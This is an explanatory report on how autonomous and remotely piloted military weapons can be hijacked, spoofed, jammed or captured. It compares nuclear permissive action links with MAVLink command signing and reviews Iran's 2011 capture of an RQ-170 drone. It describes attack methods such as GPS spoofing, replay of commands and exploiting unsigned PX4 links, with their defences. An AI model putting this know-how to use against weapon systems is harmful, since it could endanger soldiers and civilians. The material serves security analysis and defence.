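# Keeping command of autonomous military systems: protection against hijacking, false signals and capture

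## How orders reach an unmanned weapon and how control can be lost

Unmanned weapons are aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and munitions that carry no crew. People steer them from a distance by radio or satellite, or launch them with instructions already loaded. They are now ordinary equipment. Kirichenko (2025) wrote in a commentary for the US Army War College that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties in the war in Ukraine.

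Command authority is the power of authorised people to give a weapon orders, change those orders and stop the weapon. The pilot of a crewed aircraft exercises part of that power from on board. When nobody is aboard, all of it depends on equipment and on instructions prepared earlier. An enemy can try to jam the equipment, send it false signals, break into it or capture it.

### The path of an order

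The command link is the radio or satellite connection that carries orders to an unmanned vehicle and its reports back. Engineers call the outward half the uplink and the returning half the downlink. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, is a typical example. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a ground control station at the forward airfield handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission over links that reach beyond the horizon.

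Suppose a commander orders a Reaper crew to watch a road and strike a particular vehicle if it appears. The crew, normally a pilot and a sensor operator, must trust that the order came from someone entitled to give it. The ground control station then turns the pilot's inputs into messages to the aircraft. This relies on the person at the controls being authorized and the station's software being unaltered. The aircraft must check that the messages came from that station and that nobody changed them on the way. This is authentication, which means checking that an order or signal comes from its claimed source and has not been altered.

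On board, the messages reach the flight control system. The standards body ASTM (2022) defines this as the components that take the station's commands and control the flight surfaces and propulsion, sometimes including an autopilot and lost-link functions. The flight control system relies on sensors for position, height and speed, and the crew relies on the camera picture to identify the vehicle on the road. The weapon is the last to receive instructions, and a bomb that steers to coordinates will go to whatever coordinates it receives.

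The crew in the United States must also trust the aircraft, because they know only what the downlink shows. If the aircraft's position data is false, the pilot's screen shows the same false position. Authenticating the uplink protects only one stage of this path.

### Four ways to lose control

**Blocked orders.** Jamming drowns a signal in radio noise so that the receiver cannot use it. When it blocks the command link, the vehicle loses contact with its operator, a state called lost link. Aviation rules are written on the assumption that this will happen, even without an enemy. The US aviation regulator's glossary, reproduced in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, says that the aircraft is expected to "perform a predictable or planned maneuver". *System Considerations*, a guidance page on a naval aviation site, calls for automatic recovery in every case and says that an aircraft without redundant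 systems may also need a separate means of ending the flight. A design is fail-safe if a failure or loss of contact leads to a state chosen in advance as the least harmful. For a civilian drone that may be a landing, but an armed drone that lands on the wrong side of a front lets the enemy capture its hardware.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. The usual target is satellite navigation, and authenticating orders does not protect against false navigation signals. Suppose an operator sends an aircraft an authentic order to fly to a certain point, but the receiver places the aircraft five kilometres east of its true position. The aircraft will follow the order exactly and end up five kilometres west of the point, and nothing will trigger its lost-link routine. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a research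 survey, lists the main protections as cryptographic authentication of the navigation signal itself, comparison of several sensors, and software that looks for anomalies. One independent sensor is inertial navigation, which works out position from the vehicle's own measured motion without outside signals. Its error grows over time, so it is better at exposing a sudden false jump in position than at guiding a long flight.

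An enemy can also exploit a machine's predictable behavior without interfering with its signals. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, calls this "behavioral hacking". His civilian example is the stock market crash of May 2010. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct had helped cause the crash, though independent research points to a combination of causes.

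**Forged orders and altered software.** An enemy may gain some command authority over a vehicle by getting it to accept a false command, or by using malicious software to change what it does with a true one. Scharre cites two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Besides radio links, attackers can use maintenance equipment to deliver malicious software, and *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), another survey, adds attempts to talk operators into unsafe procedures.

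**Captured hardware.** Anti-tamper measures stop someone who holds a device from reading or changing its secrets. Iran's capture of an American drone in 2011 made the problem famous, and with cheap weapons it now arises every week. After a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Ukrainian officials said that the small computer in one of the drones was unencrypted. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian-language news site's digest of a New York Times investigation, experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. The wreck therefore gave them information about the whole production run.

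One of these losses can lead to another. A jammed drone may land and be captured, and the enemy may learn from it how to deceive other drones. The losses can also look alike to an observer, because any of them, or a flat battery, can bring a drone down.

### What autonomy changes

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. Much of what the press calls an AI drone belongs in the second group. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones on Ukraine"), described drones that people still fly by hand, with a neural network that recognises objects and steers the last stretch. The software is useful there because the operator's link may fail just before impact.

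Autonomy does seem to help, though the public figures are uncertain. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, and so a party to the war, told the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026) that drones with some autonomy can finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts them off. Kirichenko writes that AI raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent, which gives a useful idea of the size of the gain but is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

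The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia appear to have flown without a command link. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and computers in them but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six was transmitting no radio signals. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the aircraft towards a particular petrol station, and on the final approach it chose its own target, apparently after being trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing three people. Without a command link, there was no operator signal for defenders to jam, and the people who launched the drone could not call it back.

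A weapon that operates without a communications link depends instead on its sensors, software and advance orders, which must all stay correct until it lands or explodes. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already chosen. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours over a wide area and pick a radar for itself. If the same fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have far more time and a much larger area in which to attack one. Operators can stop launching more Harpies, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

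Scharre calls cutting the link on purpose, so that nobody can hack it, "a strange choice". It removes one way in, but malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and the owner loses the means of retaking control. He thinks the balance will usually favour more opportunity for human control. This argument is sound if the link works, but the owner gives up less by cutting a link that the enemy jams most of the time.

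Somebody has to decide beforehand what a weapon will do when it loses contact. Scharre sets out three rules for a vehicle in this situation. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that people approved earlier. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets that nobody has approved. Allowing a vehicle to do more alone makes jamming less useful to an enemy but deception more useful.

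### One flaw in every copy

Scharre's best-known argument is that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every weapon of the same type, because they run identical software, and an enemy who finds the flaw can use it against all of them. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one, and a soldier who hears an order to attack his own side can take it for a ruse and ignore it. The relevant measure of risk is therefore the damage that all weapons of a type could do before anyone stops them. Even if a weapon mistakenly attacked in only one of every 10,000 encounters with friendly forces, a campaign with millions of such encounters could still produce hundreds of attacks on the wrong side.

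In 2016 most of this was reasoning by analogy because, as Scharre says, autonomous weapons generally did not exist. He gives one case of identical systems failing together. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, an interaction that testing had missed. The source is a retired general speaking on television, which is fairly weak evidence.

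Scharre's other main case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. He argues that people in control stopped the errors from multiplying. But people were also in control when both missiles were fired, and an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Operators who have the same training and the same habit of deferring to the system can make the same mistake, so human variety protects a force only if the humans are really making the decisions.

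Running different software across a fleet is the obvious remedy, and the US Navy has tried it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post reproducing an account of tests under the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme, describes boats of a single model running autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril. An error in one company's software may not exist in the other's, so an enemy who exploits it might stop only part of the fleet. This limits Scharre's argument, but only for the parts that differ, and the boats still had the same hull.

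Mixed fleets can also fail in their own ways, even without an enemy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a naval test off California, one drone boat stalled and another, from a rival maker, ran into it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The collision shows that using several makers does not by itself make a fleet safe, but it does not show that a flaw shared by every boat would have done less harm.

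Scharre's argument is harder to apply to weapons that look different but share a part. Ukrainian military intelligence says it found in a new Russian cruise missile the same model of Nvidia computer that investigators took from the Zaporizhzhia drones. Nobody has shown a common flaw in the two, and the same board can run quite different programs. Still, a fault in the board or its basic software could affect both weapons, and different kinds of drone can depend on the same satellite navigation signals. A force with six kinds of drone may therefore be much less varied than it appears, but Scharre's argument still holds if one counts shared components and signals instead of weapon types.

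### How far to trust the record

The evidence on these risks varies in strength. Published experiments are the easiest to check, because researchers describe their equipment and conditions and others can repeat the work. They show what is possible in those conditions, often on civilian equipment, but give little indication of how often an enemy succeeds in war. Official test reports cover real weapons. Some describe attacks by a red team, testers who play the attacker with the owner's permission, but the owner decides what they may attack and how much the public may read. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets its specification, gives stronger assurance than any number of trials for the software and properties it covers, but it doesn't ensure that the position data the software receives is correct.

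A government statement has some value because it commits officials to a version of events, but they may have good reasons to leave things out. Claims by a party to a war need outside support before readers can rely on them heavily. In the case of the Zaporizhzhia drone, outside evidence supports only part of the account. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two drones, the reporters photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its product, so the computers' manufacturer is well established. The reading of the code rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, and Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, omits these reservations.

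Because of secrecy, the public record probably understates the weaknesses in these systems. An owner who discovers one has good reason to hide it until it is repaired, and sometimes afterwards. An attacker who hopes to exploit it again will also keep quiet. Embarrassing tests tend to become public through insiders. Reuters, for example, relied on a dozen people familiar with the drone boat programme and on videos it had obtained.

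Propaganda also distorts the public record. A country that recovers an enemy drone has a reason to claim it hijacked the drone, even if it only found it, and the country that lost the drone has a reason to blame a malfunction. Either account may be true. The public record therefore probably includes too many spectacular takeovers and too few quiet ones. If no takeover of a weapon has been made public, that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

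## Coded locks on nuclear weapons and signed commands for drones

The need for weapons that work only on an authorised order is older than the drone. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them for allied forces to use, including bombs for allied aircraft on constant alert and Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. American custodians were to hold these weapons until an order came. President Kennedy wondered whether this arrangement complied with American law. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further shipments to allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a deranged individual might try to fire one.

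### Locks that need a code from headquarters

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device that stops a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters a particular code. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, gives a similar definition. A guard, pilot or thief who has the weapon cannot use it until someone else supplies the code.

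Kennedy ordered the locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962). An accompanying study by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things such a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty: stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first aim at least in part, and that the available locks would deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think they could fully deal with seizure, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

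Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes for installing coded locks. Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every weapon assigned to allied forces in NATO and every American weapon committed to the alliance in Europe. It was expected to cost about $23 million, with installation complete by August 1964.

In lecture slides, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) says a permissive action link (PAL) guards against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original reason for it. He also quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". No published test exists to check this insider's boast.

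A code gives little protection if a thief can guess as often as he likes. With unlimited attempts, he can open a four-digit lock in at most 10,000 tries, but if the lock shuts permanently after ten wrong codes, his chance of opening it is one in a thousand. According to public descriptions, later American permissive action links (PALs) have a limit of this kind.

People provide much of the remaining protection. Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to notice a wrong or unauthorised act. For weapons that allies would deliver, the Department of Defense's 1996 manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* describes an order that must arrive by two routes. NATO commanders send it to the allied unit with the aircraft, and American commanders send it to the American unit with the bomb.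 The Americans hand over the bomb only when a valid order has arrived by both routes.

The same manual defines use control, the general name for all these measures, as allowing authorised use while working to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Even a lock that only delays unauthorised use gives guards time to respond. Their orders are to deny access to a weapon and, if they fail, to do whatever is necessary to get it back at once.

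### Always and never

Most safeguards against unauthorized firing also make a weapon harder to fire with authority. A nuclear weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not, a requirement that people who work with these weapons call the "always/never rule". The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the conflict between these two demands to argue against the locks, saying that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

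Wiesner conceded that a locked weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from headquarters. He wrote that getting it there could be very simple or very complex, depending on how high in the chain of command officers held it and whether different weapons had different numbers. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could release the number to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready to use as before but also bring back the earlier risk.

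The Pentagon now sets or estimates figures for both demands. In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before it has received its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million before the enabling signals arrive. These are design requirements for hardware, and nobody can calculate in the same way the chance that a trusted officer will misuse a code. For the "always" requirement, US Strategic Command estimates "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and then do everything necessary to commit the weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) gives this definition, drawing on an instruction that the institute obtained under freedom of information law. Strict authentication can lower that probability if it leads a crew to doubt a genuine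 message and do nothing, and planners can try to measure this effect.

### The dispute over the zeros

The best-known story about launch codes concerns Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's order about NATO weapons did not cover these missiles, because they stood in silos in the United States. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, and later founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. In a 2004 essay, Blair alleged that the Air Force had set the code for unlocking the missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unauthorised launch.

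After the press covered the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported this, citing a *Foreign Policy* article by a reporter who had seen the correspondence.

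Blair (2015) answered by quoting a 1973 technical manual under which the code switches were set to eight zeros in normal conditions. He said that the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering any other code. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, then changed the equipment so that crews needed a code from higher authority, and a revised checklist of March 1978 included a step for entering it. Blair also quoted the command's declassified history for 1977, which records that the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and would in future send it with the launch order.

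The denial is hard to reconcile with these documents, unless the Air Force meant that zeros on a switch nobody had to touch don't count as a code. Blair was a campaigner as well as a witness, and the passage he quotes from the official history doesn't give the digits. But the digits matter less than where the code was, because by the command's own account a launch centre had an "independent launch capability" until the change. The code therefore could not have stopped a crew that had decided to fire.

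Strategic Air Command made the change as part of a plan to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, and proposed to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, and the code from outside was meant to compensate. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along. If he is right, crews had known the missiles' code for years and had often ignored the two-person rule.

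Today, according to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons.

### Britain's letters of last resort

A weapon that needs a code from outside cannot be fired if nobody is left to send the code. Britain keeps one missile submarine at sea at all times, and an attack that destroyed London could leave the submarine's commander without a government. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board. The commander may open it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government and that the prime minister and a chosen deputy are dead. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

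No government has published a letter of last resort. The public knows about the letters from former ministers, officials and officers, several of whom spoke to the historian Peter Hennessy. They say the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The commander must first confirm that the silence from home means an attack has destroyed the government. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

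The letter is what drone operators would call a lost-link instruction, written in advance by the person who holds command authority. It would be pointless on a submarine that could not fire without a code from London. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain had not fitted permissive action links to its nuclear weapons, and that the Royal Navy had resented the suggestion that its officers might disobey orders. The British arrangement can still work if the whole government is lost, but it depends on the crew's discipline. An American submarine crew has less power to act wrongly, but it can fire only if someone with the code survives to send it.

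### How a drone checks a command

A drone can receive many messages a second, whereas a nuclear weapon may go decades without receiving an order. The drone's autopilot has to check each message with nobody on board to help. MAVLink, an open protocol for messages between drones and their ground stations, is a convenient example because anyone can read its rules. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes it as the protocol of the two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The first version of MAVLink had no authentication, and the second added optional signing.

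Signing starts before the flight, when the owner puts the same secret key, 32 bytes of data, into the ground station and the drone. When the operator sends a command, the station feeds the key, the command and the current time into a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any input into a number of fixed length, and changing even one character of the input gives a completely different number. The specification, MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, uses a standard hash function called SHA-256 and keeps only the beginning of the result as an authentication tag:

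tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + timestamp)

The station transmits the message, the timestamp and the tag, but not the key. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the tag it received. If they differ, the drone discards the message, because either the sender did not have the key or something changed the message on the way.

A correct tag would not by itself stop a replay, in which an enemy records a genuine message and transmits it again later. If an operator orders a drone to land on Monday, a recording of that order would still have a correct tag on Tuesday. The drone therefore also checks the timestamp, and discards any message whose timestamp is older than that of the previous message on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. The enemy cannot just change the timestamp, because the tag protects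 it too. The specification also tells builders to save the latest timestamp regularly, so that the drone still has it after a restart.

The MAVLink tag is made with a shared key, so it is not strictly a digital signature. Any device that can check an order can also produce one, which makes keys on captured drones valuable. With a true signature, the drone would hold a public key that can check orders but cannot create them. Bellovin mentions a claim that Kennedy's 1962 memorandum was the basis for the National Security Agency's invention of public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind true signatures. If the claim is true, coded locks on nuclear weapons and signed commands for drones have a common origin.

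Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, but on its own it does not show that the message is recent or unaltered. An enemy can replay an encrypted command without being able to read it, and some kinds of encryption let an enemy change the command by altering the scrambled text. MAVLink signing guards against replay and alteration, but an eavesdropper can read every signed command. Authenticated encryption hides a command and also reveals whether it has been altered. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, the developers' guide for companies that build drones, advises them to use an encrypted connection where one is available and signing otherwise.

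The protection also has to cover the whole route from the station to the drone. In a test on a 5G mobile network, *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) showed that a drone could carry out an altered command while the session looked normal to the ground station. This was possible because the network's own protection covered only part of the route. A tag that the station creates and the drone checks would expose the alteration.

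### Why signing fails in practice

A 48-bit tag has 2^48 possible values, so one random guess has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of matching. An enemy who sent a thousand guesses a second would need almost 9,000 years, on average, to get one false command through.

Few attackers would try. The figure holds only if the key is secret and random, signing is turned on, and the software rejects messages that fail the check. MAVLink lets an owner make a key from a typed phrase, and a key made from a common word is no harder to guess than the word. Even a strong key does not ensure that the software lets only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. Engineers on an American helicopter project tried to prove this mathematically for their software.

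The most common failure is probably that nobody turns the protection on. PX4's messages are unauthenticated and unencrypted by default, deliberately, to make development and testing easy, and its guide leaves securing the link to whoever builds the finished drone. On 31 March 2026 the US government's vulnerability database listed this as a flaw. The entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), includes a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from the government's industrial security team and recommends message signing as the remedy. The accompanying notice from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), lists the defence industrial base among the sectors concerned. These official warnings describe what an attacker could do and are not evidence that anyone has taken over a military drone this way.

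PX4 also does not replace keys automatically. Someone has to install each new key on the drone and on every station that communicates with it, so a unit with hundreds of drones will be tempted to use one key for all of them and never change it. A single leak would then expose the whole group. Scharre describes the same risk from a flaw in every copy, but here the owner created the flaw and can remove it.

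A lost key creates a small-scale version of the always/never problem. If every ground station loses the key to a PX4 drone, no radio message can restore control, and the owner has to reach the drone and reset it by hand. MAVLink allows some exceptions to the signature check. A ground station may keep showing the position of a lost drone whose key has become corrupted, ideally marked as untrusted, and a drone may accept unsigned messages over a cable. But the specification requires a system to reject all other messages that fail the check, since otherwise signing brings no benefit. PX4 also blocks any change to signing while the drone is armed, which for an autopilot means that its motors are ready to run.

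### How many drones use signing

There seems to be no public count of drones that fly with signing turned on. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) calls signing "optional and often disabled", and *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* says MAVLink systems typically operate on implicit trust, but neither gives a number.

The drone autopilot ArduPilot supports signed commands. The project's page *MAVLink2 Signing* says that signing controls whether the autopilot responds to commands and does not encrypt anything. PX4, another autopilot, was slower to support signing. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's forum, a user named John asked whether signing was even a goal, since the developers had adopted none of the proposals for it and one had been open since 2021. The reply advised him to encrypt the connection instead.

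PX4 eventually added signing, at first in a form that departed from the MAVLink standard. According to the release notes for version 1.18, a stable release, PX4 now follows the standard, and any ground station that supports signing can protect its link without special setup. This removes an excuse for leaving drones unprotected, but signing is still off until someone installs a key, and anyone who used it in version 1.17 has to install the key again. Some drones without signing have encrypted radios, so the share without signing would overstate the share open to false commands.

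### How far the comparison goes

A permissive action link and a MAVLink key both make the power to give an order depend on holding a secret. They differ most when the secret is missing. A nuclear weapon will not arm without its code, while a MAVLink drone without a key, on an unprotected link, will accept commands from anyone who can reach it. An army could require its drones to reject all commands until they have a key, which seems the better rule for armed drones. But soldiers under fire with the wrong key would then be unable to fly their drone. A force that loses drones every day might reasonably prefer an occasional hijacking to that, though nobody could accept the same trade-off for a nuclear weapon.

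The United States can also afford to surround each nuclear weapon with guards and screened staff, and to test them with red-team exercises, so the lock has to hold only until help comes. A drone that falls behind enemy lines gets no such help, and whoever finds it can work on it for as long as they like. This is routine for drone units, though nuclear planners considered a seized weapon the extreme case. Wiesner said in 1962 that his locks could not fully deal with it.

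Since 1977 a Minuteman crew has received the unlocking code only with the order to launch. A drone using MAVLink signing must carry its key because it has to check messages throughout its flight. Giving each drone a separate key would limit the damage if an enemy recovered one from a wreck, but Wiesner had already warned that different numbers for different weapons would complicate the work of headquarters. That was manageable for a nuclear stockpile under constant guard. An army that uses up thousands of drones a month would need software to issue and cancel keys, and with PX4 people still have to do that work.

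The comparison between nuclear weapons and drones is closest when no order arrives. Authentication can only verify a message that has been received, so it cannot show why one is missing. A submarine commander can take time to look for other signs that his government still exists, but a small drone that has stopped receiving signals may have only a few minutes of battery left, and it will do whatever its owner decided before take-off.

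## Captured drones, from Iran in 2011 to the war in Ukraine

In late 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel drone, and Iran showed it on television. The Sentinel is an unarmed stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin built for spying. An Air Force squadron in Nevada flew it, and fewer than ten were in operation, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). Iran says its specialists took control of the aircraft and landed it, while American officials say it malfunctioned. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the matter, so any judgement depends on accounts from people with reasons to distort the truth.

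### What Iran showed and what Washington confirmed

US officials said privately that they lost contact with the drone on 29 November. On 4 December Iran announced that it had brought the aircraft down. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan then acknowledged that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan "late last week", which would be two or three days after the date the officials gave.

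On 8 December Iranian state television showed soldiers around a tan aircraft with a damaged left wing. Anti-American banners hid its underside and landing gear. Four days later President Obama confirmed that Iran had the drone and said the United States had asked for it back, as Defense One's *US to Iran* (2011) reported.

Iran said it had taken the drone near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside its territory, and Defense One described the flight as a classified CIA mission. The first official account, which placed the flight over western Afghanistan, was incomplete at best, so there is reason for some caution about what officials said next.

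Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was "no indication of hostile activity". A senior military official told reporters there was no indication of jamming or cyber attack either, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). Government Executive remarked that it was unclear how they would know. Once the link had failed, the crew in Nevada could no longer see what the aircraft was doing. If any evidence of hacking was on board, the Pentagon's lack of it is a weak reason to rule hacking out.

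### The Iranian engineer's account

The most detailed claim of a hijacking appeared in mid-December in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The claim rests on one man, left unnamed for his safety, who said he was working on the captured drone's systems. He said Iranian specialists jammed the command link, so that the autopilot took over, and then used spoofing to make the drone land in Iran while it calculated that it was at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, they did not need to break the protection on the operators' commands.

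He also said the banners hid damage to the drone's underside, which happened because the landing place and the real base differed in altitude by a few metres.

This story fits what Iran showed, and an Iranian general had boasted in September 2011 that his forces could divert a missile guided by GPS, the American satellite navigation system. But at a conference in Chicago that October, researchers had presented a paper on taking over drones with false GPS signals. An engineer who wanted to embellish a lucky find could have built the same story from published research, so its plausibility is weak evidence that it is true.

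An unnamed senior US official called the claim "ludicrous", according to Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack? 'Ridiculous,' Official Says* (2015), a December 2011 story that now carries a later date. He gave no technical reason.

### Inertial navigation, landing and the missing days

Fulghum (2011), in *Tale of RQ-170 Hijack In Doubt as Told in Tehran*, an Aviation Week report, quoted an American analyst who said the Sentinel steered mainly by inertial navigation and used GPS only to correct the error that builds up. Jamming GPS would make the drone slightly less accurate. If a false signal made the position jump, the software that combines the two sources would treat GPS as failed and ignore it.

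That argument rules out a crude deception. It is less convincing against a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one, because the software uses GPS to correct small errors. The analyst was also anonymous, and no published document describes how the Sentinel weighted the readings from its sensors.

Encryption is another reason to doubt the engineer's account. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because a CIA drone should have used encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. They added that some experts thought the attack might have worked if the drone's designers had let it fall back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones. Whether they had is not public. Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, reported that GPS specialists thought the feat was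 possible in theory, but several doubted that it had happened.

According to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), a Sentinel that lost its link was supposed to circle until contact returned or the fuel ran out, because wind and traffic made an automatic landing too uncertain. An autopilot also needs the right runway heading and a clear approach, and matching altitudes would not supply either. If this is correct, false coordinates alone could not have produced the landing the engineer described.

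False signals could still have caused a crash. A drone that circled over the wrong place until it ran out of fuel could have glided onto rough ground, damaging its underside but leaving the rest in fair condition. But a drone with a broken navigation system might end up the same way, so the damage does little to show which explanation is right. The Aviationist also cited no document for the lost-link procedure, and the aircraft's capabilities were top secret.

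The reported delay in finding the drone, if it happened, is the hardest thing for Iran to explain. Fulghum's sources said the Iranians took days to find the aircraft, and that American intelligence officials had at one point hoped they never would. A team that had steered a drone to a chosen landing place would know where to look. Iran made its announcement five days after contact was lost, which is consistent with a search. But Iran might simply have kept quiet during that time, and the claim that it was searching comes only from unnamed people on the American side.

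### Hijacking, malfunction or neither

The malfunction explanation also leaves questions open. In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2011) wrote that it "doesn't make a whole lot of sense", because the fail-safe mechanisms should have brought the drone home. Dan Goure, an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*, thought the drone's condition pointed either to an electronic attack or to a fault in command and control. American officials later said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras. That would resolve much of the puzzle, but nobody outside Iran has been able to inspect the drone.

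In January 2012 the US Air Force chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said the service knew what had caused the crash but declined to say what it was, according to Iran Times' *US Air Force says it knows what brought drone down*. Officials had earlier told Reuters that they were looking at a combination of pilot error and technical malfunction. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Mike Rogers, said publicly that the cause was a technical problem. But at least one US official said Tehran's account might not be entirely inaccurate, according to The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?*

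Public evidence shows that the operators lost control and that Iran recovered the aircraft, but it doesn't establish the cause. A complete hijacking, with a landing at a place Iran had chosen, is the least likely explanation, because Iran would have had to overcome the navigation system, the encryption and the lost-link procedure. A malfunction is more likely, though the only support for it is official statements without data. Jamming that triggered or worsened a fault would fit nearly everything both sides have said, but there is no direct evidence for that either.

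### Iran's copies

Whatever brought the Sentinel down, Iran had it and could take it apart. In May 2014 the Revolutionary Guards showed Iran's supreme leader what they called a working copy. Iran Times' *Pasdaran say they have copied US stealth drone* (2014) found the claim reasonable judging by the exterior, but noted that the electronics were the most important part of the original. Industry sources told USNI News that the aircraft on display were cheap mock-ups (*Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake*). In November, Iran broadcast what it called a test flight. A Pentagon spokesman responded, "There is no way it matches American technology" (RFE/RL, *Pentagon Says Iranian Drone Does Not Match U.S. Technology*).

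On 10 February 2018 an Israeli Apache helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Brigadier General Tomer Bar, chief of staff of the Israeli Air Force, identified it as a Shahed 171, a jet-powered copy of the Sentinel. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, was less sure that it was the jet. He told Defense News (2018) that Iran had made two copies, the jet and a propeller-driven version named Saeqeh, and that he could see no trail of hot air in the Israeli video. Experts who spoke to the Washington Post thought the drone's shape was closer to the Saeqeh's (*The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy of a*, carried by The Day).

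Iran called the Israeli claim "ridiculous". The Israeli military gave the wingspan as about 85 feet, against 66 for an American Sentinel, which is odd for either kind of copy, though the figure may be wrong. But Israel had the wreckage, and its officials and outside experts agreed that the design came from the Sentinel, so by 2018 Iran was very probably flying a drone based on the captured aircraft.

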